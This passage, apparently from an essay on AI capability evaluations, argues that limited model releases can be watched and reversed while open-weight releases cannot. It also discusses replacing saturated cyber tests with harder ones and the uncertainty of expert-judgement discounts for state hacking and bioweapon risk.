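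The two mistakes also differ in whether a developer can undo them. OpenAI planned to widen access for defenders after launch, and a company that finds its safeguards too strict can relax them within days. A company that has published a model's weights can't take them back. So the case for discounting a test score is stronger for a limited release, which the developer can watch and reverse, than for an open-weight one.

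Developers can also replace a test that triggers too early with a harder one. The AI Security Institute reached this conclusion after Mythos Preview, writing that environments without defences would soon be unable to distinguish between the most capable models. Harder tests take time. Zero Energy needed five months, though OpenAI's second browser test needed only 12 more hours. If a tester can add the missing obstacle, measuring its effect is usually easier than arguing about it, and the developer can keep the model in limited release in the meantime.

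Some of the hardest obstacles can't be included in a test, so this reply is incomplete. As Murray and colleagues acknowledge, nobody can run a controlled trial in which a state's best hackers attack a real ministry. Nor can anyone run one in which trained biologists make a real weapon. Any discount for those cases has to come from expert judgement. In the one scenario where researchers compared human and simulated experts, their estimates of how much AI adds to the risk differed by up to a factor of ten or more. By comparison, the only discount anyone has roughly measured, for novices in a laboratory, is about a factor of three.
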